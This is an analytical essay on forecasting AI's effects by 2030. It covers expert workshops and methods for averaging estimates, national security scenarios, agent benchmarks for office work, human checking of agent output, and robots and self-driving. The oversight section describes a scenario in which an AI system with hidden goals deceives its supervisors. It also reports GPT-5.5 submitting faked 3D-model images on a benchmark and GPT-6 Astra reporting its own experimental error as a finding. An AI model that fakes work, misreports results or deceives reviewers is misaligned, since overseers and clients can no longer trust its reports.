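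Different small groups can also give answers that are hard to reconcile. The median forecast was four developers at the forefront when transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution) arrives, with an upper quartile of seven. Yet on another question, participants saw at least a 51% chance that more than ten would be at the forefront in 2030. The questions may refer to different years, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. Metaculus itself warns that the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience".

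### The IDEA protocol, step by step

Anderson-Samways and Delaney used a more formal method in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. At their workshop for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they asked who would build the first AI that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold. They counted a project as government-led only if the US government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model.

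Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. They followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

1. Participants read the questions and definitions in advance. A forecaster then trained them to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range likely to contain Metaculus's forecast on whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2026.
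2. Each participant privately entered a central estimate, a 90% interval and their reasons.
3. The organisers revealed all the estimates and reasons under pseudonyms, and participants could revise their own.
4. The organisers showed data on 35 past American innovations, such as the computer and the atomic bomb, and who had led each project.
5. A facilitator led a discussion of the disagreements.
6. Participants entered final estimates, without having to agree.
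7. The organisers averaged the central estimates, and separately averaged the lower and upper ends of the intervals.

The result was a 34% chance of a government-led project, with an interval of 11% to 61%. The 34% consists of 14% for a consortium of several labs, 9% for a single private contractor, 4% for a government lab, 4% for a company nationalised midway, and 3% for a company that the government compels to build the system.

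The forecast applies only if someone in the US builds such an AI first and does so by the end of 2035. If the chance of that is 50%, the overall probability of a government-led success is 17%. The forecast does not estimate whether the AI will exist by 2030.

The interval also needs careful interpretation, because a one-off event either happens or doesn't. The organisers asked participants for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all available information. The 11% and 61% are the average lower and upper ends of these ranges, so they describe how unsure the typical participant was. Some specialists in the IDEA protocol recommend asking for such intervals only to make people consider other possibilities, then discarding them.

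### Why estimates change after discussion

People may revise an estimate because they learn a fact, hear a better argument, discover that they misread the question, or want to agree with the group. Revisions made for the first three reasons usually improve a forecast. In the Institute's workshop, several participants missed that a question about military control assumed a government-led project, so their first answers were invalid.

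Conformity is harder to detect, and much of the protocol exists to limit it. *BARD* (2020), which describes a similar method for intelligence analysis, explains that remote, anonymous exchange reduces the influence of powerful or dogmatic members. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* also used IDEA and kept scores anonymous in both rounds for the same reason. However, participants still talk to each other, so a confident speaker can still dominate.

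Another risk is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Private first estimates help because nobody has seen anyone else's answer. But the historical data could anchor estimates in step 4. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies, and 23% of past AI developments. A tool that weighted these categories equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led project.

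Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of the data. That was reasonable if building advanced AI resembles the Manhattan Project, but less so if it resembles earlier AI research. The few who said which category had influenced them cited megaprojects most often, and none cited past AI.

The question about military control suggests how much the choice of data can matter. In the same set of innovations, military or intelligence agencies had controlled about 77% of the government-led projects, but the organisers had not yet calculated this figure when they ran the workshop. Participants put the chance of such control at 46%, and would probably have given a higher estimate if they had seen the figure.

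Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the workshop changed few minds. They base this partly on the close correlation between first and final estimates (R² = 0.9). This is weak evidence, because R² would have been 1 even if everyone had raised their estimate by 20 points. Better evidence is that individual estimates changed fairly little on average, and that the average interval stayed about 50 points wide.

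### How much depends on who attends

The Institute's organisers listed 82 candidates, partly from their own professional networks, and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. The policy experts' average forecast was 40% and the forecasters' was 28%, so a different balance between the two groups could have moved the result by several points, and a different set of experts could have moved it further. Results from the much larger LEAP panel could be adjusted for its mix of professions, but a group of 11 is too small for that to help much.

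A workshop's purpose also affects who attends. The aim of AI Pathways was to find policies that reduce existential risk, and its co-organiser had just published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. People who thought the risk negligible had little reason to spend two days there.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows how much a workshop's results can depend on who is invited. The institute deliberately recruited 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A workshop that invited only the concerned group would have reported a risk more than 160 times as high as one that invited only the sceptics.

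Different definitions can also create apparent disagreement. AI Pathways gave for-profit companies a 70% chance of building the first transformative AI and divided most of the rest about equally among non-profits, government projects and nationalised companies. The last two total roughly 20%, well below the Institute's 34% for government routes. But the 34% includes 12 points for private companies working under contract or compulsion, which AI Pathways might have counted as for-profit companies. Without them, the Institute's figure is 22%.

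### Five estimates, three answers

The organisers must also choose how to combine the estimates. Suppose five people put the probability of an event at 1%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 80%. The mean is 36.2% and the median is 30%.

A third method averages the odds instead. A probability p corresponds to odds of

o = p / (1 − p)

so the five estimates become odds of about 0.0101, 0.25, 0.429, 1 and 4. Their geometric mean is the fifth root of their product:

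G = (0.0101 × 0.25 × 0.429 × 1 × 4)^(1/5) ≈ 0.337

Converting this back with G / (1 + G) gives 25.2%. The table shows how each result would change if one person gave a different answer.

| Method | Original estimates | Lowest estimate is 0.1% instead of 1% | Middle estimate is 40% instead of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 36.2% | 36.0% | 38.2% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25.2% | 17.5% | 26.9% |

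The median isn't affected by how extreme the outer estimates are, which protects it from a careless answer, but in a small group it can depend heavily on one person in the middle. The geometric mean of odds gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. This is useful if they know something the others don't, but a single answer of 0% makes the result 0% whatever everyone else thinks. The mean uses every estimate but barely changes when one moves from 1% to 0.1%, a tenfold difference.

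The choice of averaging method matters most when forecasts differ by orders of magnitude. If the concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration are weighted equally, the mean of their forecasts is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. In the Institute's workshop, three more elaborate statistical methods gave results fairly close to the simple average.

All three simple methods treat each person as an independent source, but colleagues who have read the same reports may make the same mistake. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes a workshop in which one group of experts gave systematically higher probabilities than another. A method that accounted for how similar the answers were within each group weighted the two groups more equally, and the combined probability was lower than when every expert counted equally.

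### Does structured discussion improve accuracy?

The evidence favours structured discussion over unstructured meetings. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, cites research in which groups using the Delphi method forecast more accurately than unstructured groups. It also notes that organisers often struggle to identify real experts. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the IDEA protocol has helped groups predict which research findings will replicate. Its authors helped develop the protocol, so they have an interest in its success, but replication is a good test because others can check the predictions by repeating the studies.

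Whether people should talk or only exchange numbers is less settled. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, try to explain why experiments disagree. In open discussion, some people become more influential than others, which can make the average estimate better or worse depending on how the estimates were distributed beforehand. For example, an influential member with a higher estimate may help if most of the group starts too low, but would do harm if most of it starts too high. Exchanging only numbers has a more stable effect, and an organiser rarely knows in advance whether a group will start too high or too low.

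Discussion probably also helps more when participants know different things. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested this with language models, which forecast real events and then saw each other's answers. Accuracy improved by about 4% in groups of different models but not in groups of three copies of the same model. A workshop of like-minded experts may likewise gain less from discussion than a more varied group.

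None of this research shows that a workshop can forecast AI a decade ahead. Anderson-Samways and Delaney found only two studies of Delphi's accuracy over such long periods. They also cite a study of long-range forecasts by superforecasters, but it covered slow-changing political variables. The protocol is a good reason to prefer their 34% to an estimate from an informal meeting of the same people, but it gives little reason to treat 34% as meaningfully different from 25% or 45%.

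### Testing responses without probabilities

A workshop can also be useful without producing a forecast. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa at a workshop convened by Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the exercise.

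They combined five levels of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, which gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 futures. Like the British government, they attached no probabilities. They selected five futures mainly because they were challenging and neglected:

- AI Stall: AI barely improves but becomes more reliable and widely used
- Precarious Precipice: AI is close to human level and might suddenly advance
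- Hypercompetition: rival companies or countries control superintelligent systems
- Hyperpower: one company or country controls the only such system
- Rogue ASI: nobody can control the superintelligence

Three of the five scenarios have superintelligence by 2030. Two of those assume that people can control it, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider highly unlikely. They included controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

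Groups then looked for the risks in each future and for possible responses. This exposed weaknesses in the responses that a list of recommendations might have hidden. Some participants considered destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses to stop a rogue superintelligence, but recognised that this would cause mass starvation. An agreement to destroy the only superintelligence might fail because the country that held it could pretend to comply and continue in secret. Even in the stall scenario, participants expected wider use of AI to transform national security, so governments would still need to stay alert.

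Who took part also shaped these discussions. In the scenario where China held the only superintelligence, some participants called this the worst possible outcome, and the group found no benefits. When the US held it, participants also feared nuclear war and a military coup, but they debated whether the system might solve major global problems. Chinese participants would probably have reacted differently.

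Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the responses into two kinds. "No regrets" policies, such as better defences against cyberattacks and new pathogens, help in most futures. "Necessary bets", such as an international agreement that could halt the development of superintelligence, mainly help in one. They suggest governments may need to start on both kinds immediately, because some bets would take too long to prepare once the danger was obvious.

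That is a good argument for preparing, but governments can't fully carry out all the bets at once. The bet for AI Stall is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while one of the bets for Precarious Precipice is for countries to limit how much of society they automate. A government could promote AI in offices and restrict it in nuclear command, and it could draft wider limits without imposing them. To go further, it would have to decide which future it considers more likely, which the workshop deliberately left open.

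## What the scenarios imply for analytical work

Officials rely on analytical work to decide which future to prepare for. In this work, researchers, policy staff, financial analysts and intelligence analysts gather evidence, build models, interpret the results and report them. Almost all of this happens at a computer, so an agent could in principle do almost any part of it. But the work combines verifiable tasks with open-ended ones. For example, a program can check whether a model reproduces last year's figures, but not whether the analyst chose the right question.

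### A two-week assessment for a minister

Suppose a minister asks whether the government should subsidise home batteries, and one analyst has ten working days to answer. The table splits the job into steps and applies the published scenarios to each. The gradual column draws on the OECD's slow path and the British slowed trajectory, and the other columns on the matching faster cases. The scenarios describe abilities in general terms, so applying them to particular steps takes some interpretation.

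| Step | Days | Gradual | Continuation | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the question with the minister's office | 1 | Analyst | Analyst, with suggestions from an agent | Agent; a person approves |
| Find and summarise the evidence | 2 | Agent, given a detailed brief | Agent | Agent |
| Consult manufacturers and other departments | 1 | Analyst; an agent handles simple exchanges | Agent for routine matters, analyst for sensitive ones | Agent |
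| Model the costs | 2 | Agent writes the code, analyst chooses the assumptions | Agent; analyst reviews the assumptions | Agent |
| Weigh the evidence and recommend | 2 | Analyst | Analyst in Augmented Growth, mostly an agent in Transformation Economy | Agent |
| Write the report | 1 | Agent drafts, analyst rewrites | Agent | Agent |
| Check the report | 1 | Analyst | Analyst, helped by other agents | Other agents; people struggle to follow |
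| Answer for the advice | – | Official | Official | Official, in name |

Task length alone doesn't show how much of the assessment an agent could do, because the steps that are hardest for an agent are not the longest ones. Agreeing the question takes only a day, but if an agent gets it wrong, the remaining nine days of work are wasted. Judged only by length, the assessment might be almost within an agent's reach even after a slowdown, since it takes a person about 80 hours and agents on the OECD's slow path complete 58-hour software tasks half the time.

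In the gradual column, agents take over most of the work on evidence, modelling and drafting, which saves the analyst five of the assessment's ten days. If agents did this work instantly but the analyst needed an extra day to brief them and correct their mistakes, the assessment would take six days. Faster agents could not shorten it further, because all six days would be the analyst's own work.

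If progress stalls, agents will save analysts less time, because agents will still lose track of longer jobs. An analyst might then give them dozens of small tasks, such as summarising one study, and combine the results without help.

### Where the scenarios divide

Agents take over well-scoped tasks in nearly every scenario. Even in Slow Burn, the most cautious of the British scenarios, many office workers manage several agents at once and check on them periodically. The Government Office for Science expects these workers to spend more of their time framing problems, developing ideas and validating results.

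Framing is hard to delegate because much of what the analyst needs to know is unwritten. The minister's underlying concern may be household bills, the load on the grid in winter, or a battery factory that might close. Each concern calls for a different analysis, and her office may not want to mention the factory in an email. On the continuation paths, agents maintain working relationships and develop a detailed understanding of the people they deal with, so they could learn some of this. People still set the overall direction, except in the rapid scenarios.

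How capable agents become does not determine whether people or agents make the recommendations. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but in Augmented Growth people still review results, deal with stakeholders and set strategy. In Transformation Economy, agents carry out entire projects, and people approve only the main strategic decisions and overrule the agents less and less. If progress continues, a department that wants its analysts to keep making judgements would therefore have to make that choice itself.

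People remain formally accountable in all five British scenarios. A minister can dismiss an official or send one to answer questions in parliament, but neither would mean much for an agent. In the faster scenarios, though, the knowledge that makes accountability useful passes to agents, and an official who has only approved a recommendation may be unable to explain it.

The division of labour also affects where future experts come from. New analysts learn by finding evidence, building models and writing drafts, the tasks agents take over first. In Transformation Economy, entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors while demand for experienced experts holds up. A department that stopped hiring junior analysts in 2027 would save money at first, but in the 2030s few of its supervisors would have done the work themselves.

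### How agents performed on professional work

Two tests from autumn 2025 gave very different impressions of how close agents were to doing professional work. In the first, cited by Hobbs and colleagues, Patwardhan and colleagues tested AI systems on precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations. Expert graders judged the leading system's work as good as or better than a person's 47.6% of the time. In the second, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best agent completed only 2.5% of a collection of freelance projects.

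The freelance projects are bigger and less tidy. The researchers bought past work from professionals, mostly on Upwork, and kept 240 projects in 23 categories, each with the original brief, input files and finished product. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9, and cost a median of $200 and an average of $633. Human evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. They did not use detailed marking schemes because, in early trials, work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

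By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best result to 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the updated index. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects, but the model would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the remaining projects.

The rise came from a new scaffold and a larger budget as well as better models. The scaffold included a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. If it spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would cost about $930, which is more than the average freelancer charged, and someone would still have to check the results to find the one in six that was acceptable. Actual spending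 may have been much lower, and prices fall quickly. Still, the possible cost and the need for checking are reasons a client might not use such an agent yet.

These scores are a poor guide to the minister's assessment. The index includes data analysis but also a lot of design, animation, architecture and audio work, and it leaves out projects that require dealing with other people. The news report adds that the time a project took humans did not predict how hard it was for AI, although it does in programming. This is another reason not to apply software time horizons to office work in general.

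Epoch AI's test of AI models on its own work is closer to analysis. The institute gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

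If an employee had submitted the work, all of it would have needed revision or been unacceptable. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at those involving judgement or learning a style from examples. They suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. An analyst who made the same mistake in the battery assessment might leave a column of cost data empty and then report to the minister that the installation cost is zero.

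The average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The institute now partly automates this step. If a test drops each task once agents can do it, the average score will understate how much work has passed to them. The sample is small and reflects one organisation's standards. But newer models did not change the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the standard.

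Other tests point the same way. *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026), a June article for human resources managers, reported that agents rarely met professional standards on a new benchmark from the company Scale AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe asking leading agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

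Forecasting is an important exception. Several AI systems probably forecast as well as superforecasters on the ForecastBench test, even though forecasting takes judgement. But someone else writes the questions in such a test, and the forecasts can be checked once events settle the answers. An agent might therefore learn to estimate the price of batteries in 2030 very well before it can judge whether price is what a minister should care about.

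None of these tests covers an intelligence assessment or a policy brief. Both would probably be harder than Epoch's tasks in some respects, because intelligence sources may be trying to deceive the analyst and officials often never learn whether a policy recommendation was right. On the evidence from Epoch, agents in late 2026 can do parts of the steps in the table's gradual column but still need more correction than that column assumes.

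### Checking work that people can't fully follow

The Government Office for Science says people are in the loop when they retain "meaningful oversight or decision making authority" over what an AI system produces or does. People can have authority without meaningful oversight. For example, an official may have the power to reject a report but have little oversight of it if it rests on a model that nobody in the department understands. In the Take-Off scenario, people almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

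Time pressure can also limit human review. In the Open Frontier scenario, people remain in the loop in warfare, but many kinds of surveillance, intelligence gathering and target selection take seconds instead of hours. A person who has only a few seconds to approve an AI system's conclusion can do little more than decide whether to trust the system.

Ministers already depend on work they cannot check themselves. Few could find an error in an economist's model, so they rely on the economist's record and on reviewers and rival experts to catch mistakes. A department could assess AI agents in a similar way, by testing them on past cases with known answers or having people redo a random sample of the work.

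A simple calculation shows when weak checking is tolerable. If e is the share of reports with a serious error and c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, the share of reports that reach the minister with an error is

e × (1 − c)

| | Reports with a serious error | Errors caught | Bad reports that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent, capable reviewer | 5% | 80% | 1% |
| Weaker agent, reviewer who can't follow the work | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
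| Better agent, reviewer who can't follow the work | 1% | 10% | 0.9% |

A much better agent with an almost useless reviewer lets through about as many errors as a weaker agent with a good one. So approving work without understanding it need not make the advice worse on average, provided the agent has improved that much. But nobody can tell whether it has. A reviewer who catches one error in ten finds few errors either way, so the department risks moving from the first row to the second without noticing.

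The calculation also assumes that errors are accidental. In Take-Off, the leading system has hidden goals and deceives the people who supervise it, so its errors would be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. In a milder case that has already happened, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model on the Remote Labor Index, and only someone who opened the model itself could discover this.

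Having agents check each other's work helps only if the checker is good enough. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, tried replacing its human evaluators with AI. According to 新智元, the AI evaluators overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold, though they ranked the models roughly correctly. A checking agent can still improve a draft, as the scaffold for Fable 5 did, but it should not make the final decision on whether the work is good enough. Agents built on the same model may also miss the same errors.

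People's ability to check agents' work may also decline with disuse. In Augmented Growth, the most favourable British scenario, reliance on AI weakens many workers' thinking skills, and some cannot do their jobs when the systems fail. Doing one assessment a year without an agent would take the analyst in the table ten days and would show whether the department could still do one unaided.

### More desk research by 2030

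Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, predicts that desk-based research will flourish. It expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, and extends existing benchmark trends to estimate what such models will do. If those trends continue, AI will be able to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language, help mathematicians turn a sketched proof into a formal one, and answer open-ended questions about biology procedures.

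The scenarios project that digital work will advance proportionally more than physical work, because software and mathematics need few experiments. Laboratory work and clinical trials will slow other fields. The result would be "increasingly abundant" digital services, knowledge and analysis.

The method can only extend existing trends, so it can miss later progress on tasks where AI has shown little so far. In 2025 Epoch gave proving a substantial new theorem without help as an example of such a task, and AI has since solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Benchmarks can also overstate how useful AI is if developers tune models to them or if they leave out the hard parts of a job. Epoch found such a gap between benchmark scores and useful work in its own office test a year later. The forecast is therefore most convincing for the evidence, modelling and drafting steps of the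 minister's assessment, and is of little use for the rest.

More analysis would not automatically make government better informed. If an assessment took a day instead of two weeks, a minister could commission ten times as many, but she would have no more time to read them. Companies and campaigners could produce polished analysis just as easily. In Transformation Economy, the ease of producing such work overwhelms institutions. Choosing which questions to answer would then matter more than it does now.

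### From capability to use

Consumers have taken up AI quickly. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. Use at work is much less widespread. A quarter of British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of the staff in those firms used it. If those firms were of average size, less than a twelfth of all employees were using AI. The true share is probably higher, because large firms tend to adopt new technology first.

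The situation in the United States is similar. In September, Potts (2026) reported in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had found that use of AI at work fell short of the industry's claims. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

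That forecast describes a gradual or continuation world better than a rapid one, because an hour counts as assisted only if a person works it with help from AI. If agents took over the evidence and modelling steps completely, those steps would involve no human hours, and the figure could stop rising or even fall while AI did more of the work. The figure also doesn't distinguish between an analyst who asks a chatbot for a synonym and one who has it build the cost model.

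Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on progress in AI. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find faster ways to test drugs. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform such institutions, and criticise people who treat a bottleneck as the end of the discussion. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

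*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that adoption lags far behind invention. One of its examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Experiences like this give organisations good reason to wait for evidence from their own work before adopting AI.

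A government department has similar reasons to move slowly. Before an agent could do the battery assessment, someone would have to decide which confidential files it may read, whether it may write to manufacturers in the minister's name, and who is responsible for its mistakes. Better models do not remove the need for these decisions, though a record of reliable work would make them easier.

People who expect agents to be adopted like remote workers reply that this comparison with earlier tools is wrong. Factories had to rearrange their machines to get the full benefit of electric motors, but they say an agent that can read shared files, answer email and take instructions from a manager would fit into an existing office as a new remote employee does. The Government Office for Science builds this idea into Take-Off, in which "drop-in remote workers" flood the workforce. In Transformation Economy,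 an AI worker costs much less than a human one, and new firms built around AI pressure established ones into accepting the legal risks. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it is not evidence against the essay's argument.

The remote-worker argument depends on abilities that agents do not yet have. A new employee is useful after six months because they have learned how the office works and whom to ask, but the agents Epoch tested struggled even to learn its graphic style from examples. If progress continues as the OECD and the British office describe, agents will learn on the job to some extent, and the argument will become much stronger. Organisations would still have to write rules for agents, whereas employers can hire a remote worker quickly partly because contracts,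 vetting and employment law already exist.

Competition would also affect analysts unevenly. A bank that refused to use capable agents could lose clients to one that did, so financial analysts would face pressure to hand over more of their work as soon as doing so was profitable. No start-up can replace a finance ministry, so the ministry's analysts could keep doing the work themselves for much longer, even if agents had become better at it.

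## What the scenarios imply for robots and vehicles

Physical work changes more slowly than office work in both the OECD and British scenarios. An agent could write the minister's report on home batteries, for example, but someone still has to install the batteries in people's homes. The experts the OECD interviewed also expected physical work to change more slowly, although they considered fast progress plausible.

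### Why physical work lags

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable record of physical skills, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, so developers have to collect much of this data by running robots. Hobbs and colleagues list the shortage of good data among the main obstacles, along with weak performance in unfamiliar surroundings, a poor grasp of cause and effect, and trouble with long sequences of actions. They see promise in models that combine vision with language, and in world models, which predict how a scene will change. Robot parts are getting cheaper, so more researchers can afford to experiment and gather data.

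Mistakes matter more in physical work because they are harder to undo. A coding agent can restore the earlier version after a failed test, but a robot that drops a heavy battery down the stairs can't reverse the damage. Robots and vehicles also have less time to decide. A coding agent can spend ten minutes reasoning about its next step, while a car approaching a junction has a second or two.

Proving that a machine is safe takes a long time however good its software is. If a fleet runs for n hours without a serious accident, its owner can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n serious accidents per hour. To show that a household robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, a company would need three million hours without a serious injury. A thousand robots working ten hours a day would take 300 days to reach that total, and a major software update might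 mean starting again.

Better AI would weaken some of these obstacles much more than others.

| Obstacle | What better AI could improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce training data | Learning from fewer examples, from video and from simulation | Some practice on real robots |
| Hardware | Designs for hands, motors and batteries | Making and testing the parts |
| Mistakes that nobody can undo | Fewer mistakes and faster reactions | The harm from the rest |
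| Safety approval | Simulated tests that find faults earlier | Many hours of real operation |
| Liability | Clearer records of what went wrong | Deciding who pays |
| Production | Planning of factories and supplies | Building the factories and the machines |

The Government Office for Science expects physical automation to keep lagging after 2030 because of liability, safety, public acceptance and cost. It expects this even in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, its scenarios with the heaviest job losses. In both, though, science advances so fast that large-scale automation of physical work looks increasingly likely by 2040.

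Armed forces can ignore several of these obstacles because they accept risks that a civilian regulator would not. In Take-Off, hostile states are developing swarms of drones that fight without human intervention. Autonomous machines could therefore spread in war well before regulators allow them in hospitals.

### What robots can do in 2030

| Pace | OECD | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Simple tasks in tightly controlled settings, or harder ones after long training for a particular place | No equivalent |
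| Gradual | Increasingly complex tasks, but mostly in places such as laboratories and warehouses | Precise, repetitive tasks in places such as factories, with little need to adapt |
| Continuation | Some complex tasks outside factories and warehouses, including some among people | Some tasks among people and in changing conditions, but robots are not widespread outside industry |
| Rapid | Complex tasks in many industries, though robots mostly lag behind people unless built for the job | Complex tasks in many industries |

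The two sets of scenarios agree closely, but they share contributors and some wording. The British description of robots in a take-off repeats the OECD's almost exactly but omits the qualification that the robots mostly lag behind people. Someone who read only the British version could easily imagine much more capable robots.

The lag also supports the job outcomes described in the British scenarios. In Transformation Economy, many of the new jobs need manual skill or physical presence, and employment in physical work is fairly stable. However, robots and autonomous vehicles have begun to displace factory workers. If robots improved faster than in the scenario, people who had lost office jobs would have fewer other jobs to move into.

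In both sets, robots improve when digital AI does. Two of the OECD's variants break that link.

"Simple Robots" is a version of the slow path in which new methods give robots some of the flexibility that language models already have. On the OECD's five-point scale, the scores for physical manipulation and robotic intelligence rise from 2 to 3, as they do on the continuing path. Robots can carry out multi-step tasks despite changes in lighting, weather, clutter and the objects around them. Office agents remain assistants that need clear instructions. A government that had prepared mainly for job losses in offices might find warehouses and delivery firms changing sooner than it expected.

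"Digital-Only AI" is a version of the continuing path in which both physical scores stay at 2 and vision reaches 3 instead of 4. Agents complete month-long projects on a computer, but robots are hardly better than in late 2024. In the battery programme, agents could design the subsidy, process the applications and book the electricians, but the country would still need just as many electricians.

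The British set has no equivalent of either variant, so a transport department that wants to plan for good robots and mediocre office agents would have to write that scenario itself.

### How long a car drives without help

The OECD's extrapolations include one measure from real roads. It concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. Hobbs and colleagues start from 93 minutes of driving without human intervention, at a 50% success rate, and a doubling time of 20 months. Over the 56 months that fit their software figures, this gives

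93 × 2^(56/20) ≈ 648 minutes

or just under 11 hours. The paper, however, gives one day for the continuing path.

An earlier starting date probably explains the difference. The paper doesn't state one for driving, but we can estimate it from the slow-path figure of 10 hours. Each doubling on that path takes 30% longer than the last, so the horizon takes between 66 and 71 months to reach a length that rounds to 10 hours. Counting back from June 2030 puts the start in the second half of 2024, about a year earlier than for software. A period of 68 months reproduces all four published figures if the authors rounded the longer ones to whole days.

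| Path | After 56 months | After 68 months | Figure in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 3 hours |
| Slow | 7.8 hours | 9.9 hours | 10 hours |
| Continue | 10.8 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 day |
| Accelerate | 13.5 hours | 23.8 hours | 1 day |

This is an inference, and not every other row of the OECD's extrapolations fits a single date so neatly.

The choice of path matters far less for driving than for software. The longest driving horizon in the table is about eight times the shortest, while the OECD's longest software horizon for 2030 is almost 20,000 times its shortest. With a doubling time of 20 months, driving horizons can double only three or four times by 2030, so even a steady acceleration has little effect. A sudden improvement in driving software would have a larger one.

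None of these horizons would be long enough for a driverless taxi. If the risk of needing help is the same in every minute of a journey, a horizon of 93 minutes would mean an intervention on about one 20-minute trip in seven. With a horizon of 16.4 hours, it would be about one in 70, so a company giving 10,000 rides a day would still have to intervene about 140 times a day. If the horizon kept doubling every 20 months, the rate would not fall to one trip in 10,000 until about 2042.

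The underlying data are also poor. According to Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled*, Tesla began monthly progress updates in September 2024, mentioned improvements in measures it would not share, and stopped after missing several milestones. Outsiders had to rely on reports from Tesla owners, which Electrek considered better than nothing.

A small number of such reports can mislead. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, examined an apparent collapse in version 14's performance. An early release peaked at 9,300 city miles on the tracker, but that figure came from only a handful of drives by people with early access. The average fell as more people submitted drives, which would have happened even if the software had stayed the same. Roth also found one real decline, in version 14.3.2, and a recovery in the next release. A forecaster who fitted a trend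 through the early peak would have inferred rapid progress from too few drives.

### Why a simulated arm says little about real ones

The OECD's other physical measure comes from a simulated robot arm. AI could use it to complete tasks of 1.8 minutes, and that length was doubling every six months, slightly faster than for software. By mid-2030, the horizon reaches two days on the continuing path and passes a month on the accelerating path. The low starting point is unsurprising because horizons vary so much between kinds of work, but the fast growth is harder to reconcile with the slow progress of real robots.

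A simulator removes much of what makes physical work difficult. It can reset the scene after every failure and run thousands of attempts at once, and nothing wears out or breaks. It contains only the friction, loose cables and bent screws that its programmers thought to include. Hobbs and colleagues allow for this in their slow path, where AI handles long and complex physical tasks in simulation but struggles with them in reality.

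Long time horizons also mean less for a robot arm than for a programmer, because few jobs keep one arm busy for two days except by repeating the same short movements, and repeating a short task doesn't make it a long one. The result is useful evidence that AI is getting better at planning movements, but hardly any evidence about when a robot will be able to fit a battery in an unfamiliar garage.

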